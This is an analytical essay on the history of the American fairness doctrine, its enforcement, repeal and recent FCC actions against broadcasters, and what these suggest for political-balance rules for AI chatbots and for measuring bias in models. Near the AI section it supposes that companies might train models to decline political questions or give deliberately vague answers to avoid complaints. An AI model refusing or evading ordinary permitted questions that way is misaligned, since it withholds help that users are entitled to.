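An AI company might reasonably fear that officials who judged the balance of its answers would favour their own side. Under the fairness doctrine, American officials judged the balance of radio and television programmes for nearly four decades. Critics say presidents used the doctrine against hostile broadcasters, while defenders say it was a mild rule that rarely had consequences for a station. Both have good evidence, partly because critics mostly look at what politicians tried to do with the doctrine and defenders at what the FCC ordered.

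### From a ban on opinion to a duty of balance

Federal regulators asked for balance almost from the beginning. In 1929 the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, held that the public interest required "ample play" for competition between opposing views, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted. The commission also distrusted stations that existed to promote a cause. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes how the commission labelled socialist and trade union stations "propaganda" while treating stations with conventional politics as serving everyone.

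In 1941 the FCC turned this distrust into a rule in its Mayflower decision. The Yankee Network, a regional radio chain, often criticised President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. When the licence of its Massachusetts station WAAB came up for renewal, Mayflower Broadcasting, a former Yankee employee's company, applied to take it over. Yankee kept the licence after promising to stop broadcasting editorials, and the FCC announced that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate". Samples and Matzko note that this was convenient for Roosevelt.

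By the end of the 1940s the FCC saw that station owners were avoiding all opinion so that nobody could call them advocates. In 1949 it reversed itself and let stations editorialise, provided they also gave time to other views. The fairness doctrine therefore began partly as an attempt to reduce the timidity that critics later accused it of causing.

### What stations had to do

The 1949 report required stations to cover controversial issues and to air contrasting views, but left them a good deal of freedom in how they did so. Stations chose the format and the speakers, and they did not have to give opposing views equal time. A station could answer a one-sided programme on Monday by airing a contrasting view on Thursday.

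If nobody came forward to present the other side of an issue, the station had to find someone. From 1963 it sometimes had to provide the airtime for free. That year a committee supporting a nuclear test ban treaty asked a small station in Cullman, Alabama, for time to reply to critics, and the station wanted payment. The FCC ruled that a station that had run a sponsored programme on one side could not refuse to air the other side just because no one would pay for the time.

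Nearly all the FCC's orders to stations under the doctrine concerned the duty to air contrasting views. The FCC left the choice of issues almost entirely to the stations, and by 1985 it had found only one station in breach of the duty to cover an important issue. It made that finding in 1976, after Representative Patsy Mink complained that a West Virginia station had neglected strip mining.

Narrower rules covered personal attacks and elections.

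| Rule | What triggered it | What the station owed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attack rule (1967) | An attack on the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group, during discussion of a controversial issue | Notice, a script, tape or summary, and an offer of time to reply, within a week |
| Political editorial rule (1967) | An editorial endorsing or opposing a candidate | Notice, a script or tape, and an offer of reply time to the opposed candidate or the endorsed candidate's rivals, within 24 hours |
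| Zapple rule (1970) | Selling airtime to a candidate's supporters during a campaign | An opportunity for the rival's supporters to buy comparable time |

The personal attack rule let the person attacked reply in person, so the station could not choose the speaker. The rule exempted newscasts and attacks on foreign public figures. The Zapple rule, named after the Senate lawyer whose question prompted it, covered candidates' friends and campaign managers, whom the equal opportunities statute did not cover.

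### What happened to a complaint

A dissatisfied listener had to complain to the station first. If that failed, the listener could complain to the FCC, which would ask the station to respond only if the complaint's evidence, if unrebutted, would show a violation. According to the D.C. Circuit's *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), the complaint had to name the station, the issue, and the date and time of the programme. It also had to give grounds for believing the station had presented only one side, and say whether the station had given or planned to give time to other sides. This was hard for ordinary listeners because they would have needed to know what else the station had broadcast.

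In fiscal year 1973, the FCC received about 2,400 complaints and asked stations to answer 94 of them, or four percent, so it upheld at most 94. In those cases, it considered only whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, not whether officials would have covered the issue differently. A station that failed this test usually had to broadcast more of the neglected view.

The investigations could still be intrusive. James McKinney, who ran the FCC bureau responsible for broadcasting, told a hearing in 1985 that his staff compared tapes with local newspapers to decide whether an issue was controversial in a town perhaps 2,000 miles away. They then used stopwatches to count the seconds given to each side. They also had to judge whether a remark favoured nuclear power or something related to it.

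A case in Spokane, Washington, shows how long a fairness complaint could take to resolve. In September 1971 a complainant accused the television station KREM of one-sided coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The station replied within five weeks, and twice more after that. FCC investigators visited for four days the following June, and the FCC sent further questions in December. FCC staff cleared the station in May 1973, 20 months after the complaint.

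According to the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985), KREM spent at least $20,000 on lawyers, and its managers and journalists spent about 480 hours on the case. The city's three television stations together made about $494,000 in profit in 1972, so the legal bill alone was roughly an eighth of the average station's profit that year.

The FCC had stronger penalties than ordering more airtime. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) lists orders to stop a practice, shortened licences, fines and loss of the licence. The FCC fined stations for breaking the personal attack rule but not for general unfairness. Rowan, a former NBC News correspondent, found only two stations that had lost their licences in disputes involving fairness, and the doctrine was only part of the reason in both cases.

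### Who got to define the issue

The American Security Council Education Foundation, a group that wanted stronger defence, tried to prove with numbers that CBS was biased. It transcribed the *CBS Evening News* reports from 1972 that it considered relevant to national security and sorted their sentences by viewpoint. By its count, 3.54 percent supported the view that the threat was greater than the government thought or that the country should do more, and 61.83 percent supported the opposite. The rest agreed with current policy.

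The FCC dismissed the complaint, and in 1979 the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal by six votes to three because "national security" was too broad an issue. The group had combined reports on arms control, Vietnam, amnesty for draft evaders and the president's trip to China, although a view on one needn't support or contradict a view on another. The court allowed complaints about a broad issue only if an ordinary viewer would see that its parts were connected. Without that limit, CBS might have had to review a year or more of news without knowing which reports counted.

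Complainants had to prove bias on each issue separately. This protected broadcasters from sweeping accusations, but a network could lean slightly the same way on 30 issues and be hard to challenge on the overall pattern.

In its ruling on cigarettes, the FCC took a much wider view of what counts as taking a side. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, asked WCBS-TV in New York for time to answer cigarette commercials. The commercials didn't discuss health. In a letter of 2 June 1967, reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting*, the FCC applied the doctrine to them anyway, because they presented smoking as desirable while the public was debating its dangers. Stations that carried them had to give significant, though not equal, time to the case against smoking.

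The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's application of the fairness doctrine to cigarette commercials in *Banzhaf v. FCC* in 1968, while warning that the effect of requiring balance "may be to insure no presentation, or no vigorous presentation, at all". Anti-smoking messages then ran alongside the commercials until January 1971, when Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television took effect. But the principle was hard to confine to cigarettes. Environmental groups argued that advertisements for large cars took a side on air pollution, and in 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

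### The campaigns behind the complaints

The critics' best evidence comes from the early 1960s, when conservative preachers and commentators were buying time on small independent stations. Matzko (2021), in *The Sordid History of the Fairness Doctrine*, reports that the New Jersey minister Carl McIntire was on two stations in 1956 and more than 460 in 1963. Matzko is a historian at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

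Throughout the summer of 1963, right-wing broadcasters attacked the nuclear test ban treaty, which President John F. Kennedy wanted the Senate to ratify. Samples and Matzko write that the White House secretly organised the committee that demanded reply time in Cullman and elsewhere. Kennedy told the FCC's new chairman, William Henry, that "it is important that stations be kept fair". Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later described a "massive strategy" to harass right-wing broadcasters with challenges so costly that they would give up.

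The Democratic National Committee continued the campaign during the 1964 election. Its complaints helped win Lyndon Johnson about 1,700 free broadcasts in the final weeks. (Matzko's later article gives thousands of hours of free time over the whole race, which looks too high, since 1,700 broadcasts of 15 minutes each would total 425 hours.) According to Matzko, party operatives reported afterwards that the free time mattered less than the campaign's success in "inhibiting the political activity of these Right Wing broadcasts".

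The *Red Lion* case came out of the same dispute. On 27 November 1964, WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a 15-minute programme by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate that year. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had worked for a publication with communist connections. The station refused to give Cook free time to reply, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time whether or not he could pay.

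In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975), Friendly, a former president of CBS News, traced Cook's complaint to the Democratic Party's campaign. Matzko adds that the party gave Cook research on his opponents and paid for his health insurance, and that the Supreme Court did not know any of this when it ruled in 1969.

This history is unattractive, but it doesn't show that the FCC decided the case wrongly. Hargis had attacked Cook by name, and the station had refused him a reply. Officials did not have to decide who was telling the truth. Counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the FCC and the lower court had treated the accuracy of the attack as immaterial. The rule itself favoured neither party, but the Democrats gained from it because they had the staff to monitor broadcasts and file complaints, and because most of the broadcasters attacking people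 on these small stations opposed them.

### Whether the FCC favoured its own side

President Richard Nixon's staff admired Kennedy's methods. In one month of autumn 1969, Nixon asked them 21 times to act on news coverage he considered unfair. His aide Jeb Magruder suggested having the FCC monitor the networks and make official complaints. The FCC's new chairman, Dean Burch, had chaired the Republican National Committee.

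The White House hardly needed the FCC to influence the networks. After private meetings in 1970, another Nixon aide, Charles Colson, found the network heads "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". Samples and Matzko think the networks stayed submissive for about a year. Colson had an obvious reason to tell his bosses that his pressure was working, but CBS also told him that every administration had asked for better coverage.

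The FCC's formal decisions follow party lines much less closely. In 1970, under Burch, a Republican chairman, it refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a station near Philadelphia owned by the religious group of McIntire, a conservative. Refusing to renew a licence was the harshest penalty imposed under the doctrine.

Samples and Matzko claim that in the 1960s the FCC enforced its enhanced rules "without exception" against stations airing conservative programmes, but the cigarette ruling went against a station that CBS owned. In 1973 the FCC also ruled against NBC after a conservative group, Accuracy in Media, complained about a documentary on abuses in private pensions. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the case ended as moot after Congress passed a pensions law. The case lasted four years and cost NBC about $100,000 in legal fees.

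WXUR's owners promised to comply with the fairness doctrine when they acquired the station, but Rowan says that it blatantly excluded opposing views. The FCC's hearing examiner, H. Gifford Irion, however, had found it "almost inconceivable that any station could have broadcast more variegated opinions". The commissioners overruled him, partly because WXUR's opponents had to make their case in "an antagonistic setting". In 1972 a divided appeals court upheld the decision, relying on the owners' misrepresentation of their plans. WXUR closed even though it had broadcast an unusual amount of argument and stations that broadcast very little kept their licences.

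WXUR's case suggests that enforcement favoured conventional opinion rather than one party. The only viewpoints the doctrine required stations to present were "major" or "significant" ones, and officials reviewed each station's judgement about which qualified. Justice William Brennan thought that this tended to perpetuate established views. Unpopular stations were also likely to attract more complaints than bland ones.

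### What the defenders point to

WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, was the other station that lost its licence. It promoted segregation, refused to broadcast arguments for integration, and sometimes cut off network news reports about civil rights. The United Church of Christ objected when the station's licence came up for renewal, but the FCC renewed it anyway for a shortened term. The D.C. Circuit eventually overturned the renewal and criticised the FCC for its hostility to the listeners who had complained.

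An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes the WLBT case as the doctrine's most notable success. The case gives little reason to trust regulators, because the court had to overrule them. But it shows that a Black audience and its allies could challenge a powerful local station, which they could not have done with a segregationist newspaper.

The essay also notes that Ralph Nader used the doctrine to publicise consumer causes and that Phyllis Schlafly used it to get coverage for the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment. The National Rifle Association and Accuracy in Media still supported it in the 1980s. Conservatives who expected hostile coverage from the networks had as much reason as liberals to want a right of reply. Such broad support is hard to explain if the doctrine was simply a way for Democrats to attack their opponents.

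### Whether stations avoided controversy

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech for fear of legal trouble. The fairness doctrine gave stations a clear reason for such caution, because they might have to give somebody free airtime if they covered a dispute and could almost certainly avoid this by ignoring it.

In 1974 the FCC said it had seen no credible evidence that the doctrine reduced coverage. By 1985 it had changed its mind, and its report gave many examples of reduced coverage. A radio station in southern California cancelled a series on religious cults because of the likely cost of defending a complaint. A Pennsylvania radio station dropped a series on B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organisation. A television station would not run a paid programme on the nuclear arms race.

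Most of this evidence came from broadcasters who wanted the doctrine abolished. Their trade association supplied 45 examples, some of them anonymous, and opponents of abolition pointed out that these were very few for a whole industry. In 1982, the FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, had himself argued against the legal basis for broadcast regulation. The report replied that journalists who admit to avoiding a subject embarrass themselves and risk trouble with their regulator. That argument has some merit, but journalists are less embarrassed when they can blame a rule that the regulator already dislikes.

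The industry's survey figures are even weaker evidence. In one survey, only 45 percent of responding stations had broadcast an editorial in the previous two years. The doctrine's effect can't be determined without knowing how many would have done so if there had been no rule. A station might avoid editorials simply because they annoy listeners and advertisers.

The doctrine's supporters supplied better evidence. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners win airtime, described a fight over a proposed deposit on drink containers in California. Supporters of the deposit wrote to all 500 stations in the state asking for free advertisements to answer the industry's paid ones, and urged them to avoid the problem by refusing to sell time at all. According to the FCC, fewer than a third of those stations sold time to the industry. Anti-smoking campaigners in Miami wrote to stations before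 a local vote, and ten refused to sell time to tobacco companies.

The Public Media Center wanted to keep the doctrine, so it had no reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. The NRA and a trade group for glass manufacturers, which also wanted to keep it, likewise reported that stations turned down their advertisements on ballot measures for fear of owing free replies. The doctrine very likely reduced paid advertising on ballot measures. Some campaigners wanted this because their opponents had more money, but voters heard less from both sides.

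One man who owned two newspapers and a radio station regularly printed editorials that he was reluctant to broadcast. Dan Rather, the CBS anchor, recalled that reporters at the *Houston Chronicle* never worried about the FCC, while those at the newspaper's own radio station did. But some of the difference probably had nothing to do with the law, because a newspaper can add a page for an angry reply, while a station has only 24 hours of airtime a day.

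The evidence shows that some stations dropped some news programmes and documentaries, but it does not reliably show how many. It also does not measure what the doctrine added, such as the anti-smoking messages and the replies that stations would otherwise have refused.

The low number of penalties shows that the FCC usually deferred to broadcasters and that a station was very unlikely to lose its licence over fairness, but it doesn't show how the doctrine affected stations. Rare punishment is equally consistent with a rule that stations could safely ignore, with stations that complied willingly, and with stations that were too frightened to take risks. Rowan makes the last point by observing that "nuclear deterrence does not require occasional nuclear warfare". The analogy is useful but doesn't prove that stations were afraid, since by the same reasoning a complete absence of penalties would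 count as evidence of fear.

Rowan also describes stations that were comfortable with the doctrine. One television manager told a congressman, "We like it", because a file showing compliance helped protect the station's licence from challengers. Stations that preferred bland programmes anyway could get this protection with little change to what they aired.

### What would carry over to AI

The FCC's experience suggests that neutral wording and cautious officials would not be enough to stop partisans from exploiting a balance duty for chatbots. Much would depend on who could complain, because a party could send a chatbot thousands of questions overnight and submit the ten worst answers, whereas radio campaigners had to wait for a station to broadcast something objectionable. The company would find it hard to show that these answers were not typical without revealing other users' conversations.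 A demanding test for complaints, like the one that filtered out 96 percent of them in 1973, would therefore matter even more for AI.

Regulators would also have to define the issue. A study finding that a model leans left across 40 subjects would resemble the complaint against CBS, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would count against it. A narrower complaint about abortion would pass that test, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a later programme that balances an earlier one. The FCC judged a station's output as a whole because the same listeners could hear all of it. Someone who asks a chatbot one question sees only one answer, and an answer with the opposite slant given to another user doesn't balance it for them. A regulator would have to either examine single answers, which is more intrusive than anything the FCC normally did, or accept a balance that no individual user experiences.

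AI companies would have less to fear than broadcasters in one respect, because they have no licence to lose. The largest could also pay legal bills that would have hurt KREM, although a small developer might not be able to. But like broadcasters, they would be unsure which answers would get them into trouble, and they could easily avoid the risk by training their models to decline political questions or to reply with a few vague sentences that nobody could call slanted.

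Competition would discourage this somewhat. A radio station could fill the time with music, but people use a chatbot to get answers and may leave if it won't give them. Still, political questions may be a small enough part of the business for a company to give them up. When most California stations stopped selling advertisements, a minority continued, whereas a change at one large AI company would affect millions of users at once.

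A legislature could try to stop models from evading political questions by requiring them to answer, and to answer evenly. Officials would then have to decide which questions models had to answer and how fully. The FCC had a similar power over broadcasters but avoided using it because it feared it would end up choosing the news itself.

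## What followed the repeal of the fairness doctrine

In August 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the coverage it was supposed to encourage, but kept enforcing it. The commissioners weren't sure they could stop, because Congress might have written the doctrine into law. The doctrine ended after two more years of argument among the FCC, Congress and the courts.

Opponents of the doctrine say its repeal freed radio to discuss politics, while supporters say repeal filled radio with one-sided anger and helped polarise the country. The FCC's conduct since January 2025 shows that federal officials still judge whether broadcasters are fair, though people on both sides tend to assume they stopped after 1987.

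### How the doctrine ended

The doubt about the FCC's power went back to 1959, when Congress exempted news programmes from the rule that gives rival candidates equal opportunities on air. Congress added that broadcasters must still allow reasonable discussion of conflicting views. In *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the FCC could exempt teletext, text that stations sent with their television signal, from the doctrine. Judge Robert Bork, joined by Antonin Scalia, concluded that Congress had only acknowledged an FCC policy in 1959, not made it permanent. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Abner Mikva called that holding "flatly wrong" and argued that Congress had "ratified and codified" the doctrine.

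The ruling removed an obstacle to repeal for at least one commissioner. In *Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, Quello recalled that he had always believed the doctrine was statutory. Congress then passed a bill that would have explicitly written the doctrine into law. President Ronald Reagan vetoed it in June 1987 as contrary to the First Amendment, and Congress did not override the veto.

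The FCC already had a suitable case involving WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, that had run advertisements presenting a nuclear power plant as a sound investment. A local group, the Syracuse Peace Council, complained that the station had neglected the other side, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. The station's owner, Meredith, replied that the doctrine was unconstitutional. In early 1987 the D.C. Circuit told the FCC that it had to consider this defence. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1989) places this step between the teletext ruling and the final decision. On 4 August 1987 the FCC accepted Meredith's argument and abolished the doctrine.

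The Peace Council appealed and lost. The FCC had repealed the doctrine on two grounds, that it did not serve the public interest and that it violated the Constitution. Williams (1989), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the decision on the first ground and so did not have to rule on the second. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990. A later FCC could therefore try to restore the doctrine, though it would have to explain the reversal and defend the rule in court. Some members of Congress tried to revive the doctrine in 1989 and again in 1993, when talk-radio hosts named the proposal the "Hush Rush" bill after Rush Limbaugh, the most popular of them.

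The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted another 13 years. In June 1998 the commissioners split evenly over the rules, which left them in force. *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) objected that the legal basis for the rules had disappeared more than a decade earlier. The D.C. Circuit then told the FCC to justify the rules quickly. A dissenting FCC commissioner pointed out that the agency still had not done so over a year later, and in October 2000 the court ordered it to repeal them. The FCC deleted the last text of the fairness doctrine from its rulebook in 2011. In 2014 its staff declared the Zapple rule, which covered airtime for candidates' supporters, unenforceable.

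### Whether repeal produced talk radio

In a 1997 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa examined how many AM and FM stations had news, talk or other information formats between 1975 and 1995. If the fairness doctrine had deterred stations from covering public affairs, the number should have jumped after repeal. It did on AM, where the share of stations with an information format rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995. The increase on FM was much smaller.

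This is better evidence than the anecdotes that broadcasters gave the FCC in 1985, because nobody with an interest in repeal picked the examples. But repeal took effect for every station in the country on the same day, so Hazlett and Sosa had no stations still under the doctrine to use as a comparison. Radio was changing in many other ways in those years, and any of those changes could account for part of the rise.

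FM had overtaken AM in listening by the end of the 1970s because music sounds better on FM. AM stations were losing their music audience and needed something that sounded acceptable on a poor signal, as talk does. The 1987 repeal also freed FM stations from the doctrine, but most kept playing music. A defender of the study could fairly answer that AM had been in trouble for a decade before the jump came, but struggling stations also needed programmes to switch to, and these became much easier to get in the late 1980s.

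Satellites let a producer send one show to hundreds of stations cheaply. Limbaugh's national programme began in August 1988, a year after repeal, and a small station could carry it for far less than a local host would cost. Long-distance calls were also getting cheaper after the break-up of AT&T in 1984, and toll-free numbers let a host in New York take calls from Idaho. Comparing the years before and after 1987 can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of repeal.

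Repeal probably helped. Under the doctrine, a station that ran three hours of Limbaugh every weekday would have had to find time for other views or expect complaints like those against the conservative preachers of the 1960s. But the doctrine didn't make such programmes impossible, since those preachers had built large networks of stations while it was in force. The rise from 7 to 28 percent probably resulted from several changes together, and repeal's share is unknown.

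Format counts are also a poor measure of the range of opinion on air. If 200 stations replace country music with the same syndicated host, the count rises by 200 but only one voice has been added. The count doesn't change when a music station adds a serious local news programme.

### Whether repeal caused polarisation

People who blame repeal for polarisation mostly rely on the same growth in talk radio, and they have the same difficulty showing that repeal caused it. Their argument also fits cable news poorly, because the doctrine applied to stations with broadcast licences and never governed cable news channels. Fox News and MSNBC, which both started in 1996, would have been free to take sides even if Reagan had signed the 1987 bill. Congress could have tried to write a new rule for cable, but the Supreme Court's refusal in 1994 to treat cable like broadcasting suggests that the rule would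 have failed in court.

When the doctrine ended, ABC, CBS and NBC, whose stations it had covered, did not replace their evening news with openly partisan programmes. They wanted the largest possible audience, which gave them a reason to avoid taking sides with or without a rule. Voting in Congress had already been growing more partisan since the 1970s.

Even so, talk radio listeners who heard one side for three hours a day, with no reply on that station, may well have become more partisan, and repeal made it less risky for stations to broadcast that way. But many of those listeners chose the programme because they already agreed with it. A legislature that wanted to measure how a balance duty affected chatbots would need to avoid the design of the 1987 repeal, which changed the rule for all stations at once. It could, for instance, apply the duty to some services first and leave similar ones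 alone for a year or two.

### The rules that stayed

Repeal left broadcasters with their licences and with several older duties.

| Rule | What it demands | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunities, usually called equal time | A station that gives one candidate airtime must offer rivals for the same office comparable time if they ask | Covers only candidates; exempts genuine news programmes |
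| News distortion policy | A station must not deliberately falsify the news | The FCC has traditionally wanted evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an insider's testimony |
| Public interest standard | A station must have served the public interest to renew its licence, normally every eight years | Congress has never defined the term |

The exemption for news dates from the 1959 amendment. Lar Daly, a perennial candidate, had persuaded the FCC that news film of Chicago's mayor entitled Daly to airtime too. According to the Justice Department, Congress acted to overrule that decision. The amendment exempted newscasts, documentaries, live coverage of news events and any "bona fide news interview". FCC staff later interpreted the last phrase broadly enough to cover talk shows, including ABC's *The View* in 2002.

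The FCC developed its news distortion policy through decisions on individual complaints, without adopting a formal regulation. For decades it acted on very few complaints, because viewers who thought a report was slanted seldom had evidence, such as a memo, that a manager had ordered the slant. On 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, FCC staff dismissed complaints about election coverage against stations owned by ABC, CBS and NBC, as well as a petition against the licence of a Fox station in Philadelphia. They wrote that the agency should not be a "free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism".

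Six days later, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC reinstated the three complaints but not the petition against Fox. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites this as early evidence of bias. But the Fox petition differed from the complaints because it relied mainly on false claims about voting machines on Fox's cable channel, which the FCC doesn't license. Still, the complaint against ABC's Philadelphia station, about the moderators of a presidential debate, remained open when ABC sued 19 months later. In October 2026 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to respond to the group that wants a full commission vote on the Fox petition, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*.

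Carr has since stretched the policy to opinion polls. After reports that a pollster had fabricated results in races across the country (Rowe, 2026, *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*), he warned stations that airing "Fake Polls" could amount to news distortion or a broadcast hoax (quoted in TALKERS, 2026, *FCC Chair Carr Threatens Media Over “Fake Polls”*). Invented polls are a problem, but a station that reports one in good faith hasn't deliberately falsified anything, and the FCC's hoax rule covers only false reports of crimes and catastrophes.

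### Kimmel, Colbert and *The View*

In September 2025 the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel criticised how President Donald Trump and his supporters had responded to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On 17 September Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, told a podcast that the companies airing Kimmel's show could "take action" on him or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". Nexstar, a station owner that needed FCC approval for a merger, announced that its ABC stations would drop the show, and ABC suspended it within hours of Carr's remarks. ABC ended the suspension five days later.

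In its lawsuit, ABC describes the suspension as an exercise of "editorial judgment". The phrase is awkward in a lawsuit about coercion, but a network that wants constitutional protection for its choices has reason not to admit that a regulator made one for it. The phrase also leaves unclear how much the threat contributed, since ABC faced angry station owners and viewers at the same time. Carr's demand that the companies do something about the comedian went further than the fairness doctrine, which would at most have required airtime for a different opinion.

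The dispute over equal time began in January 2026, when the FCC told broadcasters not to assume that talk shows counted as news. The next month, Stephen Colbert told viewers of CBS's *Late Show* that the network's lawyers had kept his interview with James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the US Senate, off the air. CBS denied forbidding the broadcast and said it had only advised that Talarico's rivals might be entitled to equal time. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where the rule doesn't apply. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), Jimmy Kimmel's interview with Talarico also went to YouTube instead of television.

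Talarico had already appeared on *The View* on 2 February. The FCC responded by opening an inquiry into ABC's Houston station, then ordered it to ask for a new ruling on whether the programme was exempt. In July the FCC demanded two years of internal messages about candidates and a list of the hosts' and staff's political donations. ABC replied that the 2002 decision had settled the matter (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). Carr has said there is no need to enforce equal time against talk radio, where most of the popular political hosts are conservative.

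The rule was meant to give voters more candidates, but none appeared on *The View* between that inquiry and ABC's lawsuit in August, in an election year. ABC says it passed over several candidates and cut video clips it would otherwise have shown. As the plaintiff, ABC has a motive to say so, but *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) had reported the drop in bookings six weeks before ABC sued. California stations had reacted to the fairness doctrine in the same way, by no longer selling advertisements on ballot measures.

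CBS's new owner accepted terms closer to the old doctrine. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of CBS's parent company after Skydance promised a range of political viewpoints and an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. The FCC could not have imposed those terms by regulation without a court fight, but Skydance had little reason to challenge them because it had volunteered them to get its merger approved.

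### The review of ABC's licences

On 23 April 2026 Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had "a glow like an expectant widow". Two days later there was a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner, and on 27 April the president called the joke an incitement to violence and demanded that ABC fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply within 30 days to renew their licences, which expire between December 2028 and August 2031.

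The FCC said it was investigating whether ABC's diversity policies discriminated unlawfully in employment. According to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*, the agency's rules let it call for an early application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". It had not used this power for more than half a century until that week, and Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) notes that it had never called for applications from all of a network's own stations at once. The order also mentioned ABC's public interest obligations "more broadly". In July ABC chose not to show a presidential address live on its broadcast network, and Carr said the FCC would consider the decision in the review.

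ABC argued that the process could only hurt it. By law, the FCC may not grant a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires, so for years the agency could refuse or delay renewal but not approve it. ABC had by then answered over 600 requests and handed over more than 13,000 pages. The FCC replied that an injunction "would only hobble" its inquiry into discrimination, as quoted in MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. It also said ABC had sued too early because the agency had not decided anything.

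On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan, of the federal district court in Washington, stopped the FCC's review of ABC while the lawsuit continues. AliKhan called it "not a close case" and found that the FCC was probably retaliating against ABC for its programmes. The judge relied heavily on officials' statements, counting eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. AliKhan rejected the FCC's claim that the suit was premature, holding that starting such a review in retaliation was unlawful whatever the FCC eventually decided.

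The order is narrower than ABC wanted. *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn) reports that the network had asked Judge AliKhan to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to change its programming. The judge refused because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared beyond the review. Carr says the FCC will appeal, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026).

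### Why a dormant power still matters

The repeal removed the FCC's only general rule on balance, but the agency kept its power over broadcast licences, its undefined public interest standard and its power to approve mergers. For most of the next four decades, its leaders chose not to use these against news coverage they disliked. Carr chose to do so, and he needed no new law.

The limits on these powers mostly apply to final decisions. The FCC would need strong evidence to punish a station for news distortion, and courts would examine a refusal to renew a licence. It needs much less evidence to open an inquiry and keep it open. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, said of the revived complaint against ABC that "the process is the punishment". That may also have been true for KREM in Spokane, which the FCC eventually cleared. ABC could afford to sue, but in the same period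 KCBS, a San Francisco-area radio station, demoted an anchor and cut back its political programmes after the FCC investigated its reports on immigration agents.

AI companies do not need a licence that officials could review when they dislike a chatbot's answers, but a legislature could introduce one for an unrelated reason. Suppose Congress required a licence for the most powerful models because of the risk of biological weapons, and told an agency to renew it if the company had "served the public interest". The first officials to run the agency might ask only about weapons. Later ones could ask why the model's answers were so critical of the president's tariffs, and the company would have to respond knowing that it could lose its whole business.

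Congress could reduce that risk by listing the grounds on which the agency may review a licence and excluding the political content of answers from those grounds. It would also need to set a deadline for closing investigations, because a company has nothing to appeal until the agency reaches a decision.

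## Whether political balance in AI answers can be measured

FCC staff sometimes used stopwatches to decide whether a station had treated both sides fairly. A chatbot should be easier to test than a radio station, because a regulator can ask it the same question a thousand times and keep every answer. AI companies and academics already run tests like this, but their results differ a good deal, partly because they mean different things by balance.

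### Four things people mean by balance

Some people want a model to refuse requests from each side at the same rate. Others want it to give each side help that is about equally thorough and persuasive. A model can also seem balanced because it never states its own opinion. Some people care mostly about accuracy and want the model to report the facts, whichever side they support.

A model often can't do all of these at once. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that human activity is the main cause of global warming, and another asks for an essay arguing that it isn't. A model that writes both has shown equal willingness. Equal quality is harder, because nearly all the evidence is on one side. To make the second essay as strong as the first, the model would have to invent evidence or leave good evidence out of the first. It could add a note to the second essay explaining that climate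 scientists reject the conclusion. That would be accurate, but only one user would get a correction, and that user might well take it as the model's opinion. (An essay arguing that nuclear power kills more people than coal would cause the same trouble from the other political direction.)

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) avoids some of this conflict by counting one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, much as the FCC had to decide which were "major" or "significant". The Trump administration wants AI to be free from ideological bias but has not explained how to define or measure such bias, as Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who studies the politics of AI models, points out in *AI's Political Architecture*.

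### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the model a political quiz, as if it were a voter. The tester presents statements such as "The rich pay too little tax" and makes the model choose an answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The tester then adds up the answers to place the model between left and right.

AI models usually score left of centre on political tests. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several studies of this. In 2024 David Rozado gave eleven political quizzes to 24 models, and most of the models scored left of centre. In 2025 Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements. All of them scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral.

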